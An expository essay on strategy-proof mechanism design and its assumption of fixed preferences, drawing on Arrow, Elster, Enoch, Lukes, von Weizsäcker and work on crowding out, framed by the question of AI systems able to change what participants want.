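# Strategy-proof mechanisms and AI systems that change what people want

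## What strategy-proofness promises and what it takes as given

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules for auctions, elections and other joint decisions when participants know more than the rule-maker about what they want, and may lie about it. Its strongest guarantee against lying is strategy-proofness, which means that no participant can do better by lying than by being honest, whatever they want and whatever the others do. This guarantee takes people's wants as given. But whoever runs an auction or a vote may also be able to change those wants, and an AI system that advises people, makes recommendations and talks with them may be especially well placed to do so. How much is a guarantee of honest reporting worth when the party collecting the reports can change the wants being reported?

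### Types, profiles and the inequality

A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an outcome, such as an allocation, a price or a decision. The designer is whoever chooses the mechanism, such as a government selling radio licences, a platform selling advertising space, or possibly an AI system or the company operating it. Each participant has a type, the private information that determines how that person ranks or values the outcomes. In an auction for a painting, the type can be a single number, the most the bidder would pay. In an election, it is a ranking of all the candidates. A profile is a list with one type for each participant, and the domain is the set of types that a proven guarantee covers. The domain matters because a rule can make honesty the best choice for one kind of person and still give another kind a reason to lie.

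*Mechanism Design without Money for Fair Allocations* (Padala and Gujar, 2021) splits the designer's work into eliciting preferences and aggregating them, and one of its examples shows how a sensible way of aggregating preferences can undermine efforts to elicit them. Two people must divide three indivisible goods, which are worth 20, 10 and 5 to the first person and 5, 10 and 20 to the second. Each person values the three goods together at 35, so a "proportional" division must give each of them goods they value at no less than half of that, or 17.5. Only two divisions do so. In both, the first person gets the first good and the second person gets the third, while the middle good can go to either.

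If the rule gives the middle good to the second person, the first person can gain by claiming to value the goods at 15, 15 and 5. The first good alone is then worth less than half of the claimed total, and the only proportional division left gives the first person two goods, whose true value to them is 30 instead of 20. If the rule favours the first person instead, the second can tell the mirror-image lie. So no rule that always finds a proportional division where one exists can ensure that neither person gains by lying.

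Strategy-proofness is the absence of any such opportunity. Write f for the mechanism, t for a participant's true type, t′ for a false report, r for the list of everybody else's reports, and u(x, t) for how good the outcome x is for a person of type t. The mechanism is strategy-proof if, for each participant,

u(f(t, r), t) ≥ u(f(t′, r), t) for every type t, every report r of the others, and every misreport t′.

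The left side values the outcome of an honest report, and the right side values the outcome of a lie, both according to the same true type t. Since r ranges over everything the others could report, a participant doesn't need to predict their reports, and the guarantee holds even if all of them lie. Since t ranges over the whole domain, the designer can announce the rule without knowing what anyone wants. Padala and Gujar also define a weaker property, in which honesty only has to be best when everyone else is honest too.

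### An auction and a vote

In a second-price auction each bidder submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Ann values the item at 100 and Ben values it at 80. If both bid their true values, Ann wins, pays 80 and gains 20, while Ben gets nothing and pays nothing.

Ann cannot improve on this. If she bids 85 or 150, she still wins and pays 80, because Ben's bid sets her price. If she bids below 80, she loses the item and her gain of 20. Ben can't improve on it either. Any bid up to 99 still loses, and to win he would have to outbid Ann and pay 100 for something worth 80 to him.

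The argument does not depend on these numbers. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) credits the theorem to William Vickrey's 1961 work and proves it by considering two cases. Call the bidder's value v and the highest rival bid b. Her own bid determines only whether she wins, while b determines what she pays if she does. If b is no higher than v, an honest bid earns v − b, which is zero or more, and any other bid earns either the same amount or nothing. If b is higher than v, an honest bid earns nothing, and any other bid earns either nothing or v − b, which is now a loss. Honesty does at least as well as every alternative in both cases, so the bidder does not need to know which case she is in.

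The textbook restricts its theorem to bidders who are "selfish and greedy", meaning that they care only about their own gain and want more of it. This restriction on the domain matters because Ben's losing bid is the price Ann pays. If Ben enjoyed watching her pay more, he would have a reason to bid 95, and the proof would not cover him.

Some decisions have to be made without payments. Suppose a five-member committee must decide how much to spend on a garden, and the members' ideal amounts are $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $80,000. Their preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one ideal amount and likes an outcome less the further it is from that amount on either side. Under the median rule, each member reports an ideal amount and the committee spends the middle amount reported, which is $40,000 if everyone is honest.

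The member whose ideal is 40 gets that amount and has no reason to misreport. The member at 60 would like a higher figure, but reporting 70 or 500 leaves the middle report where it was. Reporting below 40 would lower the outcome. If this member reports 35, the five reports are 20, 30, 35, 40 and 80, and the committee spends 35. The member at 20 would like a lower figure, but any report up to 40 changes nothing, and a report of 50 raises the outcome to 50. In general, voters whose ideal is on one side of the median can only leave it unchanged or move it further from their ideal. That holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategy-proof for any odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences.

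The average lacks this property. For the same five people it is 46, and the member at 80 can raise it to 50 by reporting 100.

Like the auction, the median rule is strategy-proof only for preferences within its domain. Suppose the member at 80 is replaced by someone whose preference has two peaks. This person wants 80 or else as little as possible, because they think a half-finished garden is worse than almost none. If they honestly report 80, the outcome is 40. If they report 20, the reports are 20, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and the outcome is 30, which they prefer, so honesty is no longer their best policy.

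Strategy-proofness also concerns only what is in people's interest, which they may fail to notice. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) builds on Li's 2015 distinction between two ways to run a second-price auction, with sealed bids or with an ascending clock, on which the price rises until only one bidder remains. On the clock, a bidder only has to see that staying in while the price is below her value can't hurt, since she can always leave later, and that leaving early earns nothing. With sealed bids, she has to work through the cases above. Li calls only the clock version "obviously" strategy-proof.

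### What a designer can achieve, and on what assumptions

Both examples restrict the domain, and the field's main impossibility theorem explains why. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any way, then the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorial, meaning that one participant's favourite outcome always wins. With two outcomes, ordinary majority voting is strategy-proof. According to *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, the usual ways to avoid the impossibility are single-peaked preferences, preferences in which money enters as a simple gain or loss, and "house matching", where each person receives one item.

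Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the voting result from a more general theorem about game forms. A game form is "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". It specifies only what each player may do and which outcome follows. Gibbard asked whether, for any utilities the players might have, each would have a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Only trivial game forms meet this condition. The concept of a game form completely separates the rules from what the players want, and strategy-proofness keeps that separation.

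Under the revelation principle, any result that a mechanism achieves in dominant strategies can also be achieved by a direct mechanism, in which participants report their types, with everyone reporting honestly. This is because the designer can write each participant's strategy into the rules. *Perceptions and Truth* (2013) describes the principle's standard use, which is to prove impossibility. If no honest direct mechanism has a given set of properties, then no mechanism has them. But *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the honest mechanism need not be simple, fast or even computable, and the principle can fail when a mechanism changes its participants' motives.

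Designers who find strategy-proofness too demanding often settle for Bayesian incentive compatibility, which requires only that honesty be best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others' types and assuming the others are honest. Far more rules meet this requirement, but the guarantee depends on those beliefs.

*Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (2012) describes an auction in which two people have a claim to one good. Each submits a bid, and the higher bidder gets the good and pays the other a third of the winning bid. Of the payment rules the paper considers, only this one makes honest bidding an equilibrium when each person thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from zero to some maximum.

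Honest bidding can stop being best when beliefs change. Suppose a bidder values the good at 50 and thinks that values run from 0 to 100 but tend to be high, with a chance of (x/100)² that the rival's value is below x. Her best bid against an honest rival is then 60. Raising her bid costs her money only when she would have won anyway, which happens less often against strong rivals. In a simpler case, a bidder with a value of 90 learns that the rival has bid 30. She would bid 31 and pay about 10, whereas an honest bid would have cost her 30. Ann and Ben's auction doesn't have this weakness, because the proof that honesty is best there doesn't depend on beliefs.

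Robust mechanism design grew out of discomfort with guarantees of this kind. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, start from the economist Robert Wilson's complaint that game theorists assume too much common knowledge, for instance about one participant's estimate of what another wants. They observe that mechanisms that are optimal on paper are often too sensitive to such details for practical use, so practitioners fall back on simpler rules. They also describe famous results that fail under weaker assumptions. In the textbook model, for example, first-price and second-price auctions bring in the same revenue on average, but Fang and Morris (2006) found that this no longer holds once each bidder also receives a noisy signal of the rival's value.

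The remedy is to describe each participant more fully. A full type consists of a payoff type, which fixes what the person wants and is what "type" has meant so far, and the person's beliefs about the other participants, including beliefs about their beliefs. In a 2004 working paper, *Robust Mechanism Design*, Morris and Bergemann asked when success under every possible pattern of beliefs amounts to success "ex post" on the space of payoff types. Ex post success means that honesty stays best even after everyone's payoff type is known, provided the others are honest. In the published version, Bergemann and Morris (2005) report that with private values, where each person's valuation depends only on their own payoff type, ex post implementation is equivalent to dominant-strategy implementation. So if a rule assigns one definite outcome to each profile, a designer who assumes nothing about beliefs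 again needs the rule to be strategy-proof.

The programme relaxes many assumptions, but it usually keeps the set of payoff types fixed and assumes that each person arrives with one of them. In some of its models, a bidder's valuation depends on what other bidders know. An oil company's estimate of a field, for example, would shift if it saw a rival's drilling data. Even in these models, the modeller fixes in advance how valuation depends on information. "Robust" here means robust to what people think about one another, and doesn't cover attempts to change what people want.

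### Many possible people, none of them changed

The phrase "for every type" might seem to cover changes in what people want too. If honesty is best for Ann whether she values the item at 100 or at 70, why should it matter if someone changes her value from one to the other?

This is because types, like profiles in voting theory, represent different possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that one profile gives the preferences of certain people in one possible world, and another gives the preferences of the same people in a world where their tastes and values differ. Kenneth Arrow, who set up the framework, wanted a procedure that would work without anyone first finding out which of these worlds was the actual one. The range of profiles therefore reflects how little the designer knows. On this reading, "for every type" is a list of separate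 guarantees, one for each person who might turn up, only one of whom will.

The inequality leads to the same place. Suppose that something changes a participant from type t to type s before the reports go in, and that the participant is honest either way. The outcome moves from f(t, r) to f(s, r). Two facts about this pair follow from strategy-proofness:

u(f(t, r), t) ≥ u(f(s, r), t) and u(f(s, r), s) ≥ u(f(t, r), s).

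When a person's type changes from t to s, the new outcome is no better than the old one by t's standards and no worse by s's. These comparisons show that a t-person would not gain by claiming to be s, nor an s-person by claiming to be t, but here nobody has lied. Nothing in them prevents the change or penalizes whoever causes it, and they don't settle whether t or s is the right type to judge by. If somebody persuades Ann to lower her valuation from 100 to 70, she bids 70 and loses to Ben, and at no point does she have a reason to lie.

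Arrow required the social rankings at different profiles to be related in certain ways. In 1952 the economist Ian Little objected that if tastes change we have, "so to speak, a new world and a new order", and no reason to demand that the new order correspond to the old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, following Amartya Sen and others, that one can meet the objection by keeping the many profiles and dropping the requirements that link them. Strategy-proofness also links profiles, since it compares the outcome at one with the outcome at another. But Little's objection doesn't apply to it, because the second profile arises from someone misreporting their preferences while everyone's tastes stay the same.

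### Arrow's assumption

Arrow's theorem, which came two decades before Gibbard's, is about combining individual rankings into a social one. If people may rank at least three alternatives in any order, then every procedure that meets a few reasonable-looking conditions is either dictatorial or "imposed", meaning that some comparison comes out the same whatever people want. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article in which Arrow presented the theorem, takes "known individual tastes" as its input and models the community on a consumer with "constant wants" who faces varying prices and income. One of its conditions, citizens' sovereignty, is that people should be free to choose among the alternatives "by varying their values". Arrow does allow, in a passage on distribution, that one person's values may vary with everybody else's tastes, but in the formal set-up outcomes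 depend on values and the procedure never changes those values.

Arrow made the assumption explicit in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). As quoted on the site Quotewise, he sets aside the "game aspects" of social choice and treats people's values "as data", assuming that the way a group reaches its decision cannot change them. Arrow calls this the standard view in economic theory and in the classical liberal creed, and adds that Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had all called it unrealistic. Later work on strategy-proofness took up the games that Arrow had set aside but mostly kept the assumption of fixed values.

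Arrow also saw a problem with giving them up. If the method of choice can affect people's values, he continues, "it becomes much more difficult to learn what is meant" by calling one method preferable to another. We ordinarily compare two methods by holding people's values fixed and asking which method serves those values better. Suppose a town can settle the use of its waterfront either by a vote or by a sale to the highest bidder, and that years of voting lead residents to care about shared space, while years of selling lead them to care about private moorings. Each method does well by the values it produces and badly by the values the other would have produced, so residents approve of the result under either one. To rank the methods, the town needs some other standard, perhaps the values its residents held at the outset or the ones they would endorse after learning how they came by them,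 and those two standards may well disagree.

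## Ways in which preferences change, and the dispute over adaptive preferences

The residents of the waterfront town liked whichever method they had lived under. How much weight their approval deserves depends on how it came about. They might have learned something about shared space, grown used to it, or given up hope of a private mooring. Economists and philosophers call all of these "preference change".

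### Six kinds of change

New information is the simplest case. Ann would have paid 100 for a painting, but she hears that it is a copy and will now pay only 20. If her type is the most she would pay for this object, her type has changed even though her taste for originals has not. A modeller can show this by treating "the original" and "the copy" as different outcomes. Ann's ranking of the two then stays the same, and only her belief about which one is for sale changes.

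A person's basic tastes can change without their learning any new facts. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) mentions that he once loved quinoa salad and is now indifferent to it. Habit changes preferences through repetition. For example, someone gives up sugar in coffee, finds it bitter for a month, and then can't stand it sweet. Both kinds of change alter the person's type, although some economists, including George Stigler and Gary Becker, attribute habits to an underlying taste that never changes.

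People also adapt to limited options. A tenant who can't afford a garden may come to think of gardens as a nuisance and turn one down if offered it. Her type has changed because of what she could get. In deliberate self-shaping, a person chooses beforehand how she wants her type to change. For example, someone who wishes she liked running might go out with a cheerful friend every morning until she enjoys it.

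Finally, preferences can depend on how the options are presented. A member of the garden committee supports a plan that "keeps 90 per cent of the trees" and opposes one that "removes 10 per cent". These are the same outcome, so they have the same place in any type's ranking. Either the wording changed the member's type, or the member had no settled type before being asked. Strategy-proofness doesn't help in either case, because its inequality compares outcomes, not their descriptions.

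Some apparent changes of preference are only changes of choice. In one of Enoch's examples, a teenager ranks being a composer first, a philosopher second and a lawyer third. She finds out that she lacks the talent for composing and chooses philosophy. Her ranking is the same as before, so her type has not changed. Similarly, someone who drops a plan on learning that it costs more than expected has not changed preferences if the plan would still appeal at the expected price.

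A mechanism can't distinguish these cases. If Ann bids 20, her bid is honest whether she has learned that the painting is a copy, grown tired of the painter, or persuaded herself that she never stood a chance, and the auction treats it the same way in each case.

### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers have argued most about the tenant's case. The social theorist Jon Elster named it after the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, calls this process adaptive preference formation and uses it to argue against utilitarianism, the view that we should judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he expects to go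 without them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning and from what he calls character planning. Someone who tastes the grapes and finds them sour has learned something about them. Someone who deliberately tries to stop wanting them, as a Stoic might, is planning their own character. Enoch reports that Elster reserves "adaptive preference" for changes that happen without the person's awareness, and that Elster considers conscious changes more compatible with autonomy. Enoch thinks this view is partly right but too simple.

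The 1983 book also suggests telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the preference would reverse if the original options returned. Suppose a woman leaves her village for the city and comes to prefer city life. If she goes home and soon prefers the village again, she had adapted to her circumstances. If she keeps missing the city, she probably learned something there that going home doesn't undo.

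The test correctly identifies the fox's preference as adaptive, since he would presumably eat the grapes if he could reach them. It works less well on adaptations that are decades old. A man who grew up without a school and decided that reading was not for people like him may turn down a free class at 50, and the test would then class his preference as learned. The test is also hard to apply, because someone has to restore the options first.

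The fox can meet both Elster's test and Enoch's definition, on which his preference is adaptive only if he has convinced himself that he wouldn't want the grapes even if he could reach them. The two seem to conflict, but Enoch's condition concerns what the fox now thinks he would want if he could reach the grapes, while Elster's test concerns what he would in fact want.

### Is satisfying such a preference evidence of welfare?

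Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea of adaptive preferences to poverty. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Sen cites a health survey made near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, though the widows were, if anything, more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala who for years carried bricks for less pay than the men and regarded this as the way things were. Both conclude that we should assess people's lives partly by what they are able to do and be, not only by whether they say they are satisfied.

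Their argument and Elster's have a common core:

1. People sometimes come to prefer what they have because they cannot get something else.
2. Being unable to get something does not make it any less good for them.
3. Satisfying a preference is good evidence of welfare only if the preference responds to how good things are for the person.
4. So satisfying a preference formed in this way is poor evidence that the person is doing well.

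Nobody denies that premise 1 is sometimes true, but it may be true less often than it looks. Enoch asks which options a person with a supposedly adaptive preference is comparing. A woman in a nineteenth-century Mormon community chooses to become a man's third wife. If she prefers this to staying single in that community, she may be picking the best of her bad options, and removing that option without changing anything else would add "insult to injury". Her preference looks adaptive only if she prefers being a third wife to an equal marriage elsewhere, supposing she could have one.

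Serene Khader makes a similar point in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), drawing on cases from development work. A woman who feeds her husband and sons before herself may want more food but give it up in exchange for security. An outsider could then wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about her own health.

A person's mood can also adapt while the preference stays the same. Enoch cites Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomies, who report more well-being than they had expected to, and more than patients whose colostomies are temporary. The permanent patients would still rather not have a colostomy. The widows may have been like this, since someone can call her health fine and still want a doctor.

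Premise 2 is plausible for grapes, which taste the same whether or not a fox can reach them, but less plausible for careers. If the teenager commits to philosophy and stops longing for music, a life in philosophy may become better for her than it would otherwise have been. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner 2009) argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

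Enoch agrees that adapting is often wise but still finds something irrational in it. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it's true. Likewise, the pain of wanting what you can't have is a reason to stop wanting it, but it doesn't show that the thing is worse than you thought. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues instead that people err by changing what their reasons mean. For instance, someone who wanted a "good job", meaning an interesting one, might use the phrase to mean a secure one after ten years in a dull job.

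The most direct attack has been on Premise 3. Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that if the standard examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. For example, two fishermen might love their work equally, though one chose it from a hundred careers and the other grew up on an island with no other jobs. It would be odd to say that a good day's fishing does less for the islander. And if going hungry is bad for a woman who prefers it, it is bad for her however she came to prefer it. Nussbaum could accept this, since hunger is bad according to her list of central capabilities regardless of what anyone prefers, but then the history of the preference adds little to her objection.

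Khader gives history a smaller role. For her, a preference is suspect when it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we have reason to think the person would give it up under better conditions. A suspect preference gives us reason to talk with the person and improve the conditions, but only a weak reason to overrule them. Bruckner leaves more to the person, because he relies on the person's own appraisal of their adaptive preferences to separate good ones from bad.

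I think Dorsey's point is right about welfare itself but doesn't undermine the conclusion about evidence. Suppose half the tenants in a block would be better off with a garden and half would not, and none can have one. If every tenant adapts, they all say they don't want a garden, and their answers don't change the odds that any one of them would benefit. If only 60 per cent of those who would benefit adapt, then out of every 100 tenants, 30 wrongly say no and 50 correctly say no, so three-eighths of the refusals are mistaken. A refusal is then some evidence that a tenant would not benefit, but much weaker evidence than if nobody had adapted.

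### Preferences that injustice has shaped

Enoch asks whether a preference is the person's own, rather than whether it is good evidence of her welfare. His central case, which comes from Khader by way of Natalie Stoljar, is a young woman in a highly conservative society who starves herself so that her husband can eat more than he needs. A familiar test of autonomy is whether a person endorses her desires on reflection. This woman endorses hers completely, and Enoch takes that as a sign of how deeply she is oppressed.

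He also does not think that the content of a preference determines whether it is autonomous. Someone could make the same sacrifice out of love, in a society that neither expected nor encouraged it, and the choice would be her own. If someone used unjust means to give a person better preferences, those preferences would still not be fully autonomous.

Enoch therefore judges a preference's autonomy by its cause. A preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, and its autonomy decreases with the gravity of the injustice and the size of its causal role. Aesop's fox passes this test because nobody wronged him. He would fail if the grapes had been his by right and someone had moved them out of reach. The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases like that of a kidnap victim who spends years in a room with a piano and comes to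 love playing it. The kidnapping caused the preference, but the fact that it was unjust played no part.

Pettigrew (2024) explains in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that choices that fail Enoch's criterion lose some of their usual protection against interference. Enoch is cautious about interfering even then, because overruling the woman would also take away her say over her own life.

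Enoch's account is harder to apply when a preference is suspect only because somebody deliberately produced it. Enoch says that the injustice can't be the same assault on autonomy it is supposed to explain, or the account would be circular. So the criterion applies if a designer changes what people want by lying to them or withholding what they are owed, but if the designer uses true statements and a lawful choice of which options to show, someone must first identify a separate wrong. Enoch does not claim that injustice is the only source of an autonomy deficit, so his account leaves open whether preferences produced in this second way are autonomous.

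### Power over wants, and freedom without them

Sometimes no one in particular produced a preference. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) gives the example of a patient who consents to risky surgery because novels, films, lessons and parents have all taught them that only productive lives are valuable. The consent is sincere but does not seem completely effective.

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes treats the shaping of wants as a form of power. He starts from two narrower conceptions. On the first, the powerful are those who win open disputes. On the second, they may also keep disputes off the agenda. Lukes adds that they may prevent disputes from arising by influencing what people want, which he calls "the supreme exercise of power". An observer who looks only for conflict will then find none and conclude that everyone is content.

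One of Lukes's examples is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, US Steel, waited until 1962, although the company had hardly campaigned on the issue. To call this power, Lukes has to say what people in Gary would have wanted without the company's influence. He thinks this is fairly easy here, since people would rather not be poisoned. It is much harder where reasonable people differ, and critics have objected that an observer can then present a personal opinion as other people's "real interests".

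A parallel argument about freedom doesn't require anyone to identify real interests. Suppose being free means that nothing stops you from doing what you want. A prisoner who longs to leave is then unfree, but becomes free if he comes to like his cell. Isaiah Berlin noticed that his own earlier definition of freedom had this implication, and he rejected the definition in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969). If it were right, a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allowed. Berlin concluded that freedom depends on how many options are open to a person, including options the person doesn't want.

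Philip Pettit, in a 2011 article on Berlin, agrees and takes the argument further. He says that if you can't free yourself by adapting your wants to a closed door, you can't do it by charming the doorkeeper either, because the doors would stay open only as long as the doorkeeper liked you. For Pettit, freedom requires that nobody have the power to close them at will.

A Stoic could reply that a person who has stopped wanting the forbidden thing has gained something real. Berlin can accept this, because peace of mind can be valuable without being freedom. His argument still shows that counting frustrated wants is a bad way to measure freedom, since anyone who can change a person's wants can improve the score without giving that person more options.

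### Welfare comparisons when preferences favour the status quo

Economists face the same difficulty with welfare. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005) asks how anyone can use people's preferences to evaluate an economic system when those preferences change with the system. He answers that comparisons can remain consistent if preferences change in a particular way.

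Von Weizsäcker calls the required pattern "adaptive", but he uses the word more broadly than Elster does, to mean that people value their present situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were in a different one. His *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) gives a precise definition. If a person prefers y to x when used to x, they must also prefer y to x when used to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin and would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences satisfy this condition trivially.

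The condition allows the same person to prefer x when used to x and y when used to y. Von Weizsäcker suggests that this happens with health care, where the British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for it. To compare x and y anyway, he asks whether the person could get from one to the other through a series of steps, each an improvement by the preferences held just before it.

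Suppose a diner can choose how spicy her food is, from level 0 to level 4. She scores a dish at level s as s minus half the square of the difference between s and the level she is used to. If she is used to level 0, level 4 scores 4 − 8 = −4, so she refuses it. But level 1 scores 0.5, more than the 0 she gets now, so she accepts it. Once she is used to level 1, it scores 1 and level 2 scores 1.5, so she moves up again. She reaches level 4 in single steps, approving of each one, and no series of steps she approves of leads back down. In this sense level 4 is better for her than level 0, even though she would have refused to go there directly.

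She can't go round in a circle, because each step raises her score and getting used to the new dish raises it again. Von Weizsäcker gives a general version of this short proof, but it assumes that we can compare scores across different tastes, which economists usually avoid. Without that assumption, favouring the status quo isn't enough. He gives an example with three options:

- A person used to A ranks them B, A, C.
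- A person used to B ranks them C, B, A.
- A person used to C ranks them A, C, B.

These preferences are adaptive in his sense, yet the person happily moves from A to B, then to C, then back to A.

His first theorem rules out such circles under further assumptions. Options are baskets of goods that can vary by small amounts, slight changes in baskets or tastes do not abruptly reverse a strict preference, and more of everything is always better. His regularity condition for two goods is that if two different tastes each have an indifference curve (a line of baskets that are equally good by that taste) through the same basket, the curves either coincide or meet only at that basket. With more goods, he also assumes that an improving detour through a third basket can be replaced by one through a mixture of the first and last.

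The second theorem goes in the opposite direction. It assumes that improvements never go in a circle, and that a person with a fixed budget and fixed prices always ends up buying the same things, whatever tastes she started with. Under these assumptions, there is an unchanging function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when a series of improvements leads from x to y. V works like an ordinary measure of welfare, even though the person's preferences keep changing.

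To read V as a ranking of welfare, von Weizsäcker adds an "Improvement Axiom", which says that people prefer going through a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know their tastes will change. Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, finds this plausible for learning the piano but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. A non-smoker might not want to start smoking, even if she would enjoy each cigarette more than the last. Vanberg also worries that V could justify coercion. If V ranks level 4 above level 0, a planner might make the diner jump straight to level 4 over her objections.

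The theorems also assume that only a person's own past consumption affects her preferences, so nobody else can choose how they change. This assumption matters most when the designer can influence those preferences.

Suppose that the restaurant can, and that it begins by controlling only the menu. A diner is used to level 4. The restaurant serves her nothing above level 1 until she is used to that, and then offers her a choice between level 1 and level 4. Level 1 now scores 1 and level 4 scores 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so she stays with the mild food and honestly says she prefers it. V still ranks level 4 higher, so an economist who knew V could identify the loss, but the diner's approval alone would not reveal it.

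If the restaurant can also change how much she likes spice, V is no longer fixed. It persuades her that each extra degree makes a dish one point worse, and she steps down from 4 to 0. Then it reverses the message and she climbs back to 4. She ends where she started, having seen every step as an improvement. The theorem rules out such a cycle only for someone whose tastes change solely in response to what she eats. A later chapter by von Weizsäcker argues that people who favour what they have are harder to exploit than people who always want a change. But favouring what they have gives them little protection against someone who can also change what they like about it.

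In the 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker drops the assumption that people with the same budget end up in the same place, and considers a smoker stuck in a habit that V ranks below not smoking. He suggests that a supplier's advertising, which might have pushed the smoker towards the worse habit, is illegitimate. He is much friendlier to the "preference entrepreneur", such as Steve Jobs, who launches a product that most people would have voted against but that customers later approve of. Later approval can't distinguish the two cases, however, because smokers also buy cigarettes.

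He also extends the theory to influence between people, and argues that similar theorems hold where people mostly imitate one another. Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, adds that such influence is legitimate only if the influencers compete with one another. A designer that both runs the mechanism and is the main influence on its participants would not meet that condition.

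## Incentives that alter the motives they rely on

A designer can also change people's motives by accident. In economics, the Lucas critique, from a 1976 paper by Robert Lucas, describes a similar problem with beliefs. It holds that past behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people formed their expectations under the old one. Suppose firms have tended to hire more workers whenever prices rose unexpectedly, because they mistook the rise for extra demand. If a government noticed this and kept inflation high to create jobs, firms would learn to expect inflation and stop hiring in response to it.

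Bowles and Polanía Reyes (2009), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, extend the argument from beliefs to motives, which they call a "preference-based" Lucas critique. They begin with a recollection by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the White House in the early 1950s. Friday meetings there often ran into the evening and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody minded because the staff felt they were doing important work. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The pay may have undermined the staff's sense of service, but its cost also gave whoever had to fund it a new reason not to call meetings.

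Economists usually assume that moral and material motives are separable, meaning that a payment adds to a person's other reasons for acting without changing those reasons. Mechanism designers treat the payment as part of the outcome and assume that it doesn't change a person's type, which determines how they value outcomes. If the payment does change the type, a designer can't predict its effect from the types people had before. The designer can achieve only the results that people will support with the motives they have once the incentive is in place.

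### How much to pay when payment weakens the motive

Bowles and Hwang (2008), in *Social preferences and public economics*, model a citizen who chooses how much to contribute to a public project. One of their examples is training in first aid. The citizen trains for a hours, and a planner pays a subsidy of s per hour. She also gets some moral satisfaction from training, which the model represents by a "values" term:

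a(v + λs)

The number v is her moral satisfaction per hour when nobody pays her, and λ is how much each unit of subsidy changes it. If λ is zero, the two motives are separable. If λ is negative, the subsidy weakens her moral motive, which economists call crowding out. If λ is positive, the subsidy strengthens that motive, which they call crowding in.

The citizen keeps adding hours until the cost of another hour, g′(a), equals everything that the hour brings her. If φ is her own benefit from an hour's training, this happens when

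g′(a) = φ + s + v + λs.

The subsidy appears twice, as money and through her values, so each unit of it adds 1 + λ to her motivation. Suppose that the planner wants her to train for ten hours. Without a subsidy, her motivation falls short by the cost of the tenth hour minus φ and v. The subsidy that closes this gap is

s = gap / (1 + λ).

Suppose the tenth hour takes time and trouble worth 20 to her, benefits her by 2 and gives her moral satisfaction worth 12, leaving a gap of 6. A planner who thinks motives are separable pays her 6. If λ is −0.4, that payment reduces her moral satisfaction by 2.4, so it closes only 3.6 of the gap and she stops before the tenth hour. A planner who knows about the effect pays her 10, which reduces her moral satisfaction by 4 and leaves a net gain of 6, enough to close the gap.

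At λ = −1, every unit of money destroys a unit of moral satisfaction, and no subsidy can close the gap. Below −1, she trains less as the subsidy rises. In either case the planner should pay nothing and give up the target. If training increases after the planner introduces a subsidy, the planner can conclude only that λ is above −1, not that the moral motive has survived intact.

Bowles and Hwang show that whether a planner should use incentives less when they work badly depends on the planner's aim. A planner with a fixed target has to pay more, as long as λ is above −1. Critics of incentives have usually concluded that planners should pay less. Richard Titmuss, who argued against paying blood donors in *The Gift Relationship* (1971), and the economist Albert Hirschman both thought that planners relied too heavily on incentives.

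If the planner instead wants to maximize citizens' total welfare, crowding out might raise or lower the best subsidy. It makes each unit of subsidy less effective, but it also reduces contributions, which makes additional contributions more valuable if the project has diminishing returns. In a simulation with 10,000 citizens and steeply diminishing returns, the best subsidy rises from 0.671 without crowding out to 0.769 at λ = −0.9, but each citizen's contribution still falls from 0.215 to 0.024. As λ gets closer to −1, the best subsidy soon falls, reaching zero at −1. With constant returns, crowding out always lowers the best subsidy, as Titmuss and Hirschman would expect.

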